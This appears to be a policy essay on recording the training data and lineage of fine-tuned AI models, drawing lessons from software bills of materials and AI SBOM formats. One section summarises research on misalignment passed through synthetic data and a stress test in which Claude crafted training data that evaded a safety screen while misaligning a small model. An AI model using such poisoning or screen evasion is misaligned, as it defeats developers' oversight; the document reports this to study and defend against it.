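Suppose company A trained its base model partly on 200,000 scanned books it bought from a data broker. The collection is not publicly known, so A can comply with the EU template by reporting private text datasets that include copyright-protected books. Company B fine-tunes A's model on medical questions and answers, and company C fine-tunes B's model on customer-service transcripts. A novelist suspects the collection contains her book and asks all three companies.

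| Company | What it can truthfully state | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the book is in the collection, though the template only requires a general description | Nothing relevant |
| B | The book is not in B's data; B started from A's model; A reports private datasets with books | Whether A trained on the book |
| C | The book is not in C's data; C started from B's model; B names A as its parent | Whether A trained on the book, or whether B described its own data correctly |

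C can honestly say that the book is not in the data it added, but it doesn't know about the rest. C might easily write "this model was not trained on pirated books" in good faith, because its own data is clean, but nobody below A in the chain can know whether that is true. If B had published nothing, which EU rules would usually allow, C might not have A's description to pass on.

Now suppose A had published the root hash of its corpus at release, and B and C had each included the hash of their parent's record in their own. The novelist still learns nothing when she asks. If she sues, though, a court can order A to produce the corpus, and she can check it against the hash A published before the lawsuit. If her book is there, she also knows that C's model descends from weights trained on it. B and C can pass on the commitment to the full corpus without knowing what the corpus contains. The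 scheme still depends on A having committed to the corpus it actually used.

A data summary can describe a derivative model badly, as with MAI-DS-R1, a version of the DeepSeek-R1 language model that Microsoft trained further. In its summary, Microsoft (2025) states that text data "is not part of the training data". That cannot be true of the model as a whole, and it is hard to see how it could be true of Microsoft's own training. The model card, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, is more candid about what the model inherited and warns that it may retain biases from the original DeepSeek-R1.

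### How complete the documentation is

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that began publishing audits in 2023, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their origins. On popular hosting sites, it found that licences were missing more than 70% of the time and that error rates were above 50%. Its follow-up, presented in 2025, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third carried a restrictive licence, but over 80% of the source content in the widely used ones came with non-commercial restrictions. The restrictions were often lost between the source and the dataset, before any model existed, so even a perfect record of which datasets a model used would omit them too.

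Model developers also disclose little about their training data. Orr reports that Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index found in December 2025 that training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. OpenAI's disclosure under AB 2013, as Orr describes it, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, which are categories that would apply to almost any large model.

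*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search for every summary published under the EU rule. The search found four, plus a similar Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The researchers scored the five on 242 points, giving more weight to the important ones. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Phi-4's scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Hugging Face had modified its SmolLM3 model from an earlier one but gave no details of that model. The researchers deducted nothing for this because they could not tell what the law requires when the earlier model has no summary.

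The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker based on the same method, had found 80 summaries by December 2026 and listed 46 models that seemed to lack a required one. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google scored above C+ on either measure, and the top grades went to smaller or publicly backed projects. The 46 models include OpenAI's GPT-OSS and IBM's Granite 4.1, open-weight models that anyone can download and build on. A fine-tuner of either model who wants to follow the Commission's template has no parent summary to link to.

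These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not whether its answers are true, and a provider with little to report can do well. Bria AI, which reports training only on licensed data, scored 94.7% for usefulness although the template requires providers to disclose almost nothing about licensed data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Bielik v3 11B Instruct* (2026) gave Bielik's summary a C+ for usefulness, mainly because SpeakLeash described categories of website and didn't list domains.

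Enforcement may improve the numbers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Orr doubts that more detail would bring real accountability, because a list of sources does not explain why a developer chose them or how anyone could contest the choice. That objection is strong where the concern is bias, but it matters less to a copyright holder, who mainly needs to know whether a work is in the training data.

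*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes Sourcelume, an Apache Software Foundation project meant to make claims about data easier to check. Sourcelume provides a common machine-readable format for recording a dataset's origin, custody and licence, and a registry that serves each record at a stable identifier. The team tested the format on a Danish training corpus, DFM Mímir, one dataset at a time. Sourcelume has since added a record type for models, inspired by software bills of materials. The model's producer lists the records of the datasets it used, with token counts and shares, and marks its disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. A sample project demonstrates this with a tiny model.

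Sourcelume does not judge whether a licensing claim is true, as its founders make clear. It helps with naming, so a reader can look up and compare two producers' claims without reading two PDFs. A fine-tuner that lists all its own data has fully disclosed its own step but only partly disclosed the model, so the format's disclosure field would have to distinguish the two. Full provenance is also much easier to provide for a tiny demonstration model than for one whose parent came from a company facing copyright lawsuits, which Orr notes have given developers a reason to stay vague.

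### What a list of sources leaves out

If every developer in a chain named its training data, committed to it and proved that it used nothing else, a copyright holder would have most of what she needs. Someone trying to predict the model's behavior would still be missing a great deal, because training data written by another model can carry that model's traits even when the text never refers to them.

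*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a model can pick up traits from another model's output even after the data has been filtered. The researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out every answer that broke a strict numerical format and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. They then used a teacher that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and had become misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers its developers did not intend, and they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The new student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. The original model gave none, and control students gave them less than 1% of the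 time.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The paper's proof for a simple case helps explain why. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small step Δ, its outputs on any input differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that change and Δ is a positive multiple of |JΔ|², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about.

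A developer could accurately describe the owl data as 10,000 number sequences with no personal information or copyrighted text without saying which model generated them, which is the important fact. California requires developers only to state that they used synthetic data. The EU template requires providers to name the teacher model if they generated the data themselves or had someone else do it. If they downloaded a public synthetic dataset, they must report the dataset but need not name the teacher.

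Lineage records could help here because the danger is greatest when teacher and student share an ancestor, and a record that names both would show when they do. Bielik v3 shares an ancestor with one of its two teachers, Bielik v2.3, which SpeakLeash also built from Mistral 7B v0.2. There is no sign that v3 picked up anything unwanted, but a reader can see the connection. Microsoft avoided most of the problem at the start of its own chain. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens without any synthetic data from language models, and that it tried to remove AI-generated text from what it collected. That statement covers only pre-training.

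Screening the data is not a reliable safeguard either. In a stress test published in October 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model, and let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. An outside supplier of data might not get so many attempts, and larger models may respond differently. Still, a developer could truthfully sign a record stating that its data passed a safety screen even if that data misaligns the model.

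A regulator who cares about behaviour therefore has to test the models themselves. Data records are still useful for deciding which ones to test. When a model turns out to have a dangerous trait, inspectors can use the records to find its parents, its teachers and the models that learned from it, and test those next.

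## What software bills of materials taught

Few model developers publish the records needed to trace a chain of derivatives, and an obvious remedy is to require them. Governments have tried this with ordinary software since 2021, asking suppliers for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Researchers have now examined tens of thousands of these files.

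Software bills of materials can be very long. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,000 popular GitHub projects and found that the average JavaScript project relied on 1,143 other components, called dependencies. Its developers had chosen only about a tenth of them. The rest were transitive dependencies, included because other components needed them.

Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021, shows what SBOMs are for. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to write their logs, and it let attackers run their own code on affected machines. Many companies did not know whether they used Log4j, because it could come in as part of another component. Those without SBOMs had to search their software or ask every supplier. Novikov, Fucci and colleagues point out in *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) that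 a company with SBOMs could check its dependencies for the affected versions and start patching.

An official who learns that a popular base model has a dangerous trait, or that its developer trained it on a library of pirated works, has to find the products built on that model, just as a security team has to find the products that contain a vulnerable software component. In both cases the list of components has to be complete, because someone who searches it and finds nothing will assume that the product is unaffected.

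### Mandates since 2021

In May 2021 a US executive order made SBOMs part of federal software procurement. That July, NTIA published the minimum elements of an SBOM, with seven data fields: supplier name, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationships, SBOM author, and timestamp.

A separate federal policy covered how suppliers develop their software. Two memoranda, from 2022 and 2023, told agencies to obtain a signed form from the producer before using certain third-party software. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) calls the form a self-attestation because producers vouched for their own development practices. The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026 the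 White House budget office, OMB, withdrew both memoranda. OMB's director wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes".

Agencies may still use the form. They may also write contracts that require a current SBOM on request, and for a cloud platform it should describe the software actually running. Whether a supplier to the US government must provide an SBOM therefore now depends largely on the buying agency.

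The rule for medical devices is firmer. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to include an SBOM when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration, so an official can check for it before the device goes on sale.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products and becomes fully applicable in December 2027. *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, summarises manufacturers' duties. They must create an SBOM in a common machine-readable format for every product with digital elements that they place on the EU market, and keep it up to date. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, those the developers chose directly. Manufacturers must give it to the market surveillance authorities on request, but need not publish it.

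### The minimum elements of July 2026

On 29 July 2026, 18 agencies from 14 countries replaced NTIA's list with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners include agencies from Germany, France, Japan, India and South Korea. The new list has 17 data fields instead of seven. It sets out what buyers should ask for and suppliers should provide, but creates no legal requirements.

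| Subject | 2021 | 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Not among the seven fields | The SBOM author's digital signature | Recipients can check who issued the file and that nobody altered it |
| Component hash | Not among the seven fields | Hash of each component's executable file, and the algorithm | Existing security processes already rely on hashes |
| Generation context | Not among the seven fields | Whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build | The contents can differ from one stage to another |
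| Coverage | Top-level dependencies | All components, including transitive dependencies | The 2021 rule reflected what tools could do, not what users needed |
| Missing information | "Known unknowns" | Whether the author does not know something or is withholding it | Organisations found the old wording ambiguous |
| Maker of a component | Supplier name | Component producer | "Supplier" could also mean a distributor |

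The distinction between unknown and withheld would be especially useful for AI models. In the earlier example of the scanned books, company C does not know what A trained on, while A knows and prefers not to say. If both leave the field blank, their records look the same, but if C writes "unknown" and A writes "withheld", an official knows whom to ask. CISA adds that recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.

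The coverage rule is demanding because it is meant to let recipients draw conclusions from a component's absence. If a newly reported vulnerability affects a component that the SBOM does not list, they should be able to conclude that the product is safe from it.

The signature has a narrower purpose. CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of an SBOM as separate from the minimum elements. Those elements apply to AI software too, but they add no fields for models. The G7 countries covered models in their own guidance in May 2026.

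### Mandates and procurement drive supply

Publishers rarely volunteer an SBOM. Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 repositories, nearly all of them popular projects on GitHub, for SBOMs made for security, licensing or compliance, excluding test files and academic examples. Only 152 repositories, or 0.56%, had one. This understates how many projects have SBOMs, since a supplier can send one to customers without publishing it, but it is a fair measure of what outsiders can find.

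ENISA surveyed 334 organisations in late 2025, two years before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, and found that 78% had begun to adopt SBOMs. Of all respondents, 44% were running pilots or limited projects, 25% used SBOMs broadly and 9% had a mature, automated process. The Act had significantly accelerated investment in SBOM tools at 43% and had a moderate influence at another 29%. The sample is skewed towards likely adopters, because about two thirds of respondents were large organisations and most already knew that the Act applied to them. Even so, the survey is good evidence that a law can increase investment before anyone enforces it.

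The files seldom reach customers, though. When ENISA asked organisations how often commercial software makers supplied an SBOM with the products they bought, 39% answered "never", 39% "rarely" and 2% "always". Only 10% had made SBOMs mandatory in their supplier contracts, and 45% said that no more than a quarter of their suppliers met their SBOM requirements.

A lineage rule modelled on the Cyber Resilience Act could easily have the same result. Company A would keep a record of its base model and show it to officials on request, but company B, which fine-tunes that model, would have no record to link to. For B to get the record, the rule would have to require A to pass it on, or buyers would have to demand it.

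### Automation decides quality

People usually generate SBOMs with a tool, which largely determines what the file contains. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, analysed 78,612 SBOMs from public code, of which 77,092 were readable. The 2021 minimum elements require an SBOM to show which components depend on which, yet 52.9% left this out. In another 8.8%, most components had no connection to anything else. The choice of tool explained between 41% and 65% of the variation in whether a file contained these relationships, depending on how finely the tools were divided. The choice between the two main file formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, explained about 0.1%.

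Bhuiyan and colleagues tested GitHub's built-in SBOM generator on their 10,000 projects. None of the files met the 2021 minimum, because the generator never names a component's supplier. Every file did record component names, unique identifiers, dependency relationships, the author and the time.

Tools also differ in which components they list. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared each result with the project's lockfile, which gives the exact version of every dependency.

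| Tool | Share of JavaScript dependencies listed | Share of Rust dependencies listed |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

Most of the JavaScript gap arises because Syft and Trivy are designed to leave out development dependencies, the components that programmers use to build and test a product but do not ship with it. Syft does this inconsistently. In one project that used the package manager npm, it listed all 2,249 production dependencies and none of the 4,930 development ones, but in two projects with other package managers it listed both kinds in full. Prado and colleagues argue that both lists are useful, since attackers also target build tools. They blame the standards, which explain how to describe a dependency but not which dependencies to include.

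Syft and Trivy did worse on projects without a lockfile. They produced empty SBOMs, which a careless reader could take to mean that the programs had no components.

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six SBOM tools on 3,287 projects, mainly in C and C++, Java and Python. On average, pairs of tools agreed on only 7.84% to 12.77% of the packages in a project, depending on the language. Every tool filled in all the fields that the file formats require, so their files would have passed a simple validity check. Wang and colleagues call this a "dangerous illusion of completeness", because those fields mostly describe the SBOM rather than the software.

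For AI, the scope problem is whether a record must name the teacher model in a distillation, or the model that wrote some of the synthetic data. If the rule doesn't say, tools will handle these cases differently, and two honest developers with the same training history will publish different records. Software companies already want similar guidance, and 31% of ENISA's respondents said a profile of a "good enough" SBOM would help.

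Software also has to fill in the fields that matter for the rule. Publishers on Hugging Face type in the parent model's name by hand, but a training program could record both the parent and the compute automatically.

### Shared identifiers

Two records are hard to connect if they use different names for the same thing. Prado and colleagues give the example of hexo-generator-alias, a JavaScript package that one project took from a fork on GitHub. Syft identified it by a URL, cdxgen by a commit hash and Trivy by its version number, 0.1.3. All three are accurate, but a program that compared the records would find three different components.

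Matching packages by name alone can make tools seem to agree much more than they do. Wang and colleagues found that two of the tools they compared agreed on 76% of the packages in C and C++ projects when only the names had to match. Agreement fell to under 3% when the version or the package URL, a standard identifier for software packages, also had to be somewhat similar. One of the two tools rarely supplied a package URL.

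A vague entry can also mean that the component's own dependencies are missing. GitHub's generator lists them only if it knows which version of the component the project uses. Bhuiyan and colleagues discovered this when they looked into why every transitive dependency in their sample had a version number. The generator had left out the others. Only 29.9% of the Python projects had a version for every top-level dependency.

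Model chains have the same weakness. A program that tried to follow the chain from SpeakLeash's "Mistral 7B v0.2" would have to guess which files the name refers to. A hash would identify them, but developers would have to agree on what to hash, because the same weights saved in two file formats have different hashes.

### Unread records change little

Organisations that have SBOMs often do little with them. In ENISA's survey, 44% of respondents called the gap between generating and using SBOMs moderate and 23% called it significant, while only 7% had closed it. Security and development teams were the main readers, at 34% each, while 15% of organisations reported use by legal or compliance teams and 5% by procurement. Legal, compliance and procurement teams would need to read lineage records, because the rules at stake concern legal duties and purchasing decisions.

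*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) ranks producing SBOMs among the least adopted security tasks and reports that consuming them "is not yet happening". Its interviewees may still see these tasks as compliance checkboxes that nobody strictly enforces.

Even people who use SBOMs can easily misread gaps in them. Zięba-Kozarzewski tested a system that ranks vulnerabilities by urgency and gives a score of zero to any component that the program seems unable to reach. The system treated a component as unreachable if the SBOM showed no path to it. The test covered 18 SBOMs containing 14 confirmed cases of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in practice. With its separate flag for such vulnerabilities switched off, the system suppressed five of the 14, including a case of Log4Shell. When it treated a missing path as "unknown" instead, all five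 came back. This was a small test of one system, so it is weak evidence of how often the error happens.

The CycloneDX format lets authors declare whether a list is complete, which would prevent this misreading. Zięba-Kozarzewski found such declarations in 59 of 61,691 CycloneDX files, or 0.1%. Adding a place for "unknown" to a standard therefore won't achieve much unless tools fill it in by default. Readers would similarly misread a blank parent field in a lineage record as meaning that the developer had trained the model from scratch.

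### Whether it is too early to judge

Defenders of SBOMs, including CISA, reply that adoption has only begun and that the tools have improved greatly. The 2021 document asked recipients to tolerate mistakes because the practice was immature. The 2026 version drops that request on the ground that recipients can now expect accurate data.

Some evidence supports this. cdxgen's results above show that a tool can find nearly every dependency when a lockfile exists. Some of the worst figures are also old. Nearly half of Zięba-Kozarzewski's files came from a single automated project that ran SBOM generators over public code in 2022. Without those files, the share that lacked dependency relationships falls from 52.9% to 42.3% overall, and from 74.1% to 18.1% for cdxgen's own files. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) notes that the latest versions of the tools have reduced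 one cause of disagreement. *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central* (2025), a study of a large registry of Java packages, cites earlier research that found limited but clearly growing use of SBOMs.

The evidence on quality is weaker, and CISA's confidence in the data looks premature. Wang and colleagues ran their six tools in October 2024 and again, with newer versions, in October 2025. The main problems remained, and the newer versions often gave different results from the older ones. The researchers also checked 100 Python projects by hand and found 660 packages. Each tool found less than 58.5% of these packages, and accuracy on licences was below 20%. Part of the problem lay in the projects themselves, which gave no explicit version for 74% of the packages. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of the research literature, also describes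 the generating tools as often immature, incomplete and inconsistent.

ENISA's forecast for 2027 also needs care. In its headline figure, 79% of organisations expect to have the necessary SBOM maturity by the time the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies. But in the breakdown, 57% expected to get there within 18 months and 30% thought they would need two years or more, when they had only two years.

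The defence is therefore convincing on the supply of SBOMs, since the main European law has yet to take full effect. It is less convincing on their quality, because better tools can't decide what belongs in the file. For lineage records, the scope and identifiers should be settled before the duty to keep them starts. The EU's one-third rule already applies, but it has no agreed record format.

### Where the analogy fails

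An outsider can check an SBOM against the software. Components usually remain recognisable as files or packages, so a buyer can scan the finished product and compare the results with the supplier's list. CISA recommends binary analysis tools, which examine the compiled program, for finding components that the SBOM omits. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a government meeting about software supply chains, describes a participant who asks suppliers for the source code and generates a new SBOM from it.

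Scanning misses some components. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis by Kawaguchi and colleagues of more than 3,500 packaged applications from Docker Hub. About half included software that someone had installed by hand, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations. Code copied from another project is even harder to detect. cdxgen looks for it by file name and gives these matches its lowest confidence score. CISA asks SBOM authors to record copied code as a dependency.

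A model's parent is more like the copied code than the packaged library. Fine-tuning changes the parent's weights in place, and the finished file has no separate part that came from the parent, no label identifying the parent, and no equivalent of a lockfile. Researchers could measure how inaccurate SBOMs are because they had a reliable list to compare them with. Nobody could repeat Prado and colleagues' study on a large set of lineage records, because only the developers know the models' true lineage. Tests that compare two models would not fill that gap, because they need a candidate parent to start from.

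Model developers also have more reason to leave things out of their records. The SBOM errors in these studies are mostly accidents of software design, and a company gains little by omitting a logging library, whereas naming its parent model may mean admitting that it must follow that model's licence or that its total compute is over a legal threshold. SBOM error rates are therefore probably a poor guide to lineage records, where some gaps would be deliberate.

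The remedy also differs, because a company that finds Log4j in a product can replace it with a patched version and keep the rest, but it can't remove an unlawful dataset used three generations back from a model's weights in the same way. It would have to retrain from a different parent or withdraw the model. Because the record would support a much more expensive decision, other people would have more reason to dispute it.

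Provenance is in one respect easier to record for models than for software. A typical fine-tuned model has one parent and a few datasets, not a thousand components, and the training program has to load the parent's weights before it can start, so it can hash them then with little extra computation. Build attestations, such as those that follow the SLSA framework and use Sigstore's signing service, offer a way to sign that information as part of the training job. Recording it at that point matters more than it does for software, because a software supplier that forgot to make an SBOM can scan the product a year later and recover most of the list, but a developer who lost track of which weights a model started from may have no way to find out.

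## What an AI bill of materials records and omits

A training program that hashed the parent model's weights and counted its own operations would still need a standard place to record the results. The obvious candidate is an AI software bill of materials (SBOM), which extends the ordinary list of software components to models and datasets. The G7 countries have agreed on what an AI SBOM should contain, and the two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models. These fields can identify a parent model and describe a dataset fairly well, but none holds a figure for training compute.

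### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published its minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". The 50 elements are grouped into seven clusters, which cover the SBOM file, the AI system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security and its performance. These elements are voluntary and supplement the general SBOM elements, because an AI system is also software. Ten of the 50 relate to derivation.

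| Element | What the author enters |
|---|---|
| SBOM dependency relationship | That one component includes another, or is "largely derived from" it |
| Model identifier | At least one machine-readable identifier, such as a package URL or a commit hash |
| Model hash value | Hash of the weights or the model file |
| Model producer | One or more names, which can include firms that did only the fine-tuning |
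| Model description | Capabilities, known limitations and lineage |
| Model properties | Architecture, number of weights and similar facts |
| Model training properties | The types of training, for example through a link to a model card |
| Dataset hash | Hash of the dataset file |
| Dataset provenance | Sources, collection methods, processing and how anyone made synthetic data |
| Dataset sensitivity | Whether the data includes personal, copyrighted or other sensitive material |

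Lineage has no element of its own. It falls under "Model description", along with capabilities and limitations, and the parent model appears only in the examples, which the group calls illustrative. The lineage example is broad, covering models used for distillation as well as fine-tuning, and any known derivatives. But an author could claim to have filled in the element by writing "a medical assistant adapted from a leading open model", which doesn't name the parent.

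The "largely derived from" relationship is more useful to a program because it links two specific components. The working group included it so that an SBOM could show forked software and fixes carried back to older versions, but did not define "largely". A fine-tune or a quantised copy surely qualifies. The term is less clear for a merge of ten models, since each parent may have contributed only a tenth, and for a distilled student, which contains none of its teacher's weights.

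None of the 50 elements covers training compute, and a reader can't work it out from them. "Model properties" gives the number of weights, but no element gives the number of training tokens, which the usual estimate also requires. The examples under "Dataset statistical properties" are measures such as the mean, variance and skewness. "Infrastructure hardware" covers the machines on which the system is deployed, not the ones that trained it. Even with every element filled in, a reader could know that a model has 70 billion weights but not whether it took 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

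The omission is understandable because the working group wrote the list for security teams, who need to find every system that contains a compromised model, and a FLOP figure doesn't help them do that. But companies may come to treat the list as the standard set of records to keep. In its briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects requests for AI SBOMs to become more common in corporate and government purchasing. It also notes that the elements overlap with the documentation the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Those duties are separate from the Act's compute thresholds, so a company that based its records on the G7 list would still have to collect its compute figures separately.

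### Parents in CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 elements describe what to record but do not set a file format. CycloneDX is the more explicit format on ancestry. Its current version, 1.7, became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) last December. A model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model", and its lineage goes into a "pedigree" object with lists of ancestors, descendants and variants. Each ancestor is a component entry and may have its own SBOM, so a reader can follow the chain upwards. The list of descendants is less useful, because a publisher can enter only the children it knows about when it writes the file.

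CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, dated March 2026, tells BOM authors to use the pedigree for fine-tuning, quantisation, format conversion, pruning and adapters. The list omits merging and distillation. A merged model fits easily because a model can have several ancestors, but whether a distilled model's teacher counts as an ancestor is much less clear. The pedigree also has no dedicated field for how a model was derived from its parent, so a fine-tune that used 10²⁴ FLOP and a quantised copy that used almost none can have identical ancestor entries unless the author explains the difference in the free-text description.

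The guide shows how to identify a model exactly. In its sample record for Qwen-7B, the package URL ends in a 40-character commit hash, which fixes one revision of the Hugging Face repository. The guide gives a single quantised file its own URL in the same way. But its sample pedigree, for Unsloth's version of Llama 3.2, identifies Meta's original only by its repository name, with no revision. In the sample from CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, a made-up speech model has a parent called "base-phoneme-model", version 0.9.0, and links to the parent's own records. Those links are plain web addresses without hashes, so whoever controls the site could replace the records. Records that copy these samples will fail the third condition, although the format makes it possible to meet it.

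*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes the open process SPDX used to develop its fields for AI models and datasets. Over 82 meetings, 92 participants considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. SPDX released these in version 3.0 in April 2024, grouped into an AI profile and a dataset profile. Only five fields are required for a model and six for a dataset. All five required model fields come from SPDX's general vocabulary and apply equally to ordinary software. The working group prioritized adoption over completeness and left the more ambitious fields for later releases.

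That choice was defensible, given how few SBOM authors fill in even the basics, but it means that a valid SPDX record can contain very little. The conformance rules for SPDX's *AI* profile require each model to have exactly one declared licence (the one its publisher states) and exactly one concluded licence (the one the SBOM's author believes applies). They contain nothing about parent models or datasets.

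SPDX expresses lineage through typed relationships between components. The SPDX list for version 3.0.1 includes "descendantOf" and "trainedOn", but nothing specific to fine-tuning, quantising, merging or distilling. A record can still describe distillation by showing that the teacher generated a dataset and that the student trained on it. This suits the EU's training data template, which calls for the name of a teacher model, and the EU's compute rule, which leaves out the teacher's training. Everything else about the process goes into SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field, a single text string for data, algorithms, fine-tuning and evaluation results. A developer could write a FLOP figure there for a person to read, but a program searching many records could not reliably find it.

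CycloneDX lets SBOM authors declare how complete a list is, though few do. These declarations suit derivative models particularly well. A fine-tuner that has listed all its own data but none of the parent model's can mark the list as incomplete because it covers only the fine-tuner's own components.

### Energy instead of compute

Both formats record energy use. CycloneDX added its energy fields in version 1.6, and the guide explains that they are meant to support the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their known or estimated energy use to the authorities on request. This requirement also covers the computational resources used in training, but CycloneDX has no field for those. In CycloneDX, an author can make a separate energy entry, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), for each of nine activities, including training and fine-tuning. SPDX's *EnergyConsumptionDescription*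 stores a quantity and a unit.

Energy use gives a rough estimate of training compute. Suppose a developer reports that training took 2 million kWh on H100 chips. At the Commission's assumption of half the peak speed, each chip performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the figure covers only the chips, drawing their full 700 watts, the run took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it also covers servers and cooling, and these bring the total to 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 70%, while the Commission allows an error of 30%. Either way, the model is clearly below 10²⁵ FLOP.

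Energy works better for the EU's one-third test, because the test is a ratio. If a fine-tuner and the parent model's developer used similar chips and measured energy the same way, the conversion factor from energy to compute cancels out, and the ratio of their energy use is close to the ratio of their compute. The method fails when the hardware differs. For example, a fine-tuner whose chips did twice as much work per kWh could add 40% of the parent's compute but report only 20% of its energy.

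Some of the compute that the EU counts, such as generating private synthetic data, also doesn't clearly fit any of CycloneDX's energy activities. "Data-preparation" covers cleaning, labelling and conversion, and "inference" covers answers from a hosted model, so developers could reasonably choose different categories for the same synthetic data generation.

A correctly formatted number can also be wrong. The guide's energy example, for a model it calls fake, pairs 0.4 kWh of gas-fired electricity with 31.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but a gas plant emits roughly half a kilogram per kWh, or about 0.2 kg for that amount. In SPDX's explanation of its own energy field, 0.0042 kWh becomes 0.042 kWh. These documentation errors are harmless, but a format check would accept the same kind of mistake in a real record.

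CycloneDX comes closest to recording compute in its "formulation" object, which describes how someone made a component. It can list the chips, software and tasks of a training run, and can record both the declared process and what actually happened. The guide's sample lists an H100 card, a software container from NVIDIA and a training workflow, but gives no running time and no chip count beyond the one card. With those two numbers and an assumption about how busy the chips were, an official could estimate the compute much as the Commission does.

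CycloneDX could easily add a standard way to record training compute. It already reserves property names for facts that have no field, such as the languages a model supports, and could reserve one for compute. Until it does, every company that publishes the figure will have to invent its own name for it. The EU's two counts would each need their own property, and a place for the estimation method would also help.

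New versions of both formats are on the way. SPDX (2026) issued the first release candidate of version 3.1 for testing in January and warned that some features might change. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), a presentation by the co-chair of SPDX's AI and dataset group, lists updates to both profiles, an increase in relationship types from 59 to 76, and better support for provenance and the AI Act, but doesn't mention a compute field. CycloneDX scheduled version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. Its announcement covers threat models, privacy, licences and raw materials but not training compute. However, version 2.0 will record the technique, tool and evidence behind each determination, along with a confidence level and the name of whoever made it, and will allow a supplier's and an auditor's conclusions to be recorded side by side. Compute estimates would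 benefit from being recorded the same way.

### Three generations on paper

To see how much of this helps with the actual rules, suppose that three companies fill in every G7 element and publish their records, including energy data, in CycloneDX. Company A, the developer from the earlier examples, trained a base model of 70 billion weights using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly on a collection of scanned books. Company B fine-tunes it on medical questions and answers, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A new company, D, quantises B's model to four bits so that hospitals can run it on cheaper machines.

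In plain words, the records would contain roughly this:

- A's record identifies the model and its files by hash and lists no ancestors. It describes two kinds of training data, public web text and a private text collection that includes copyrighted books. Training took 2 million kWh.
- B's record gives new file hashes and names A's model, at an exact revision, as the ancestor. It lists one dataset of medical questions and answers, and 340,000 kWh for fine-tuning.
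- D's record covers a single file with another new hash and names B's model as the ancestor. The description explains that D reduced the weights to four bits. There are no datasets, and the energy use is a few kWh.

| Question | A's record | B's record | D's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is the immediate parent? | None listed | Answered | Answered |
| How did the publisher make this model from its parent? | Does not apply | Free text | Free text |
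| How much compute did this step take? | Energy only | Energy only | Energy only |
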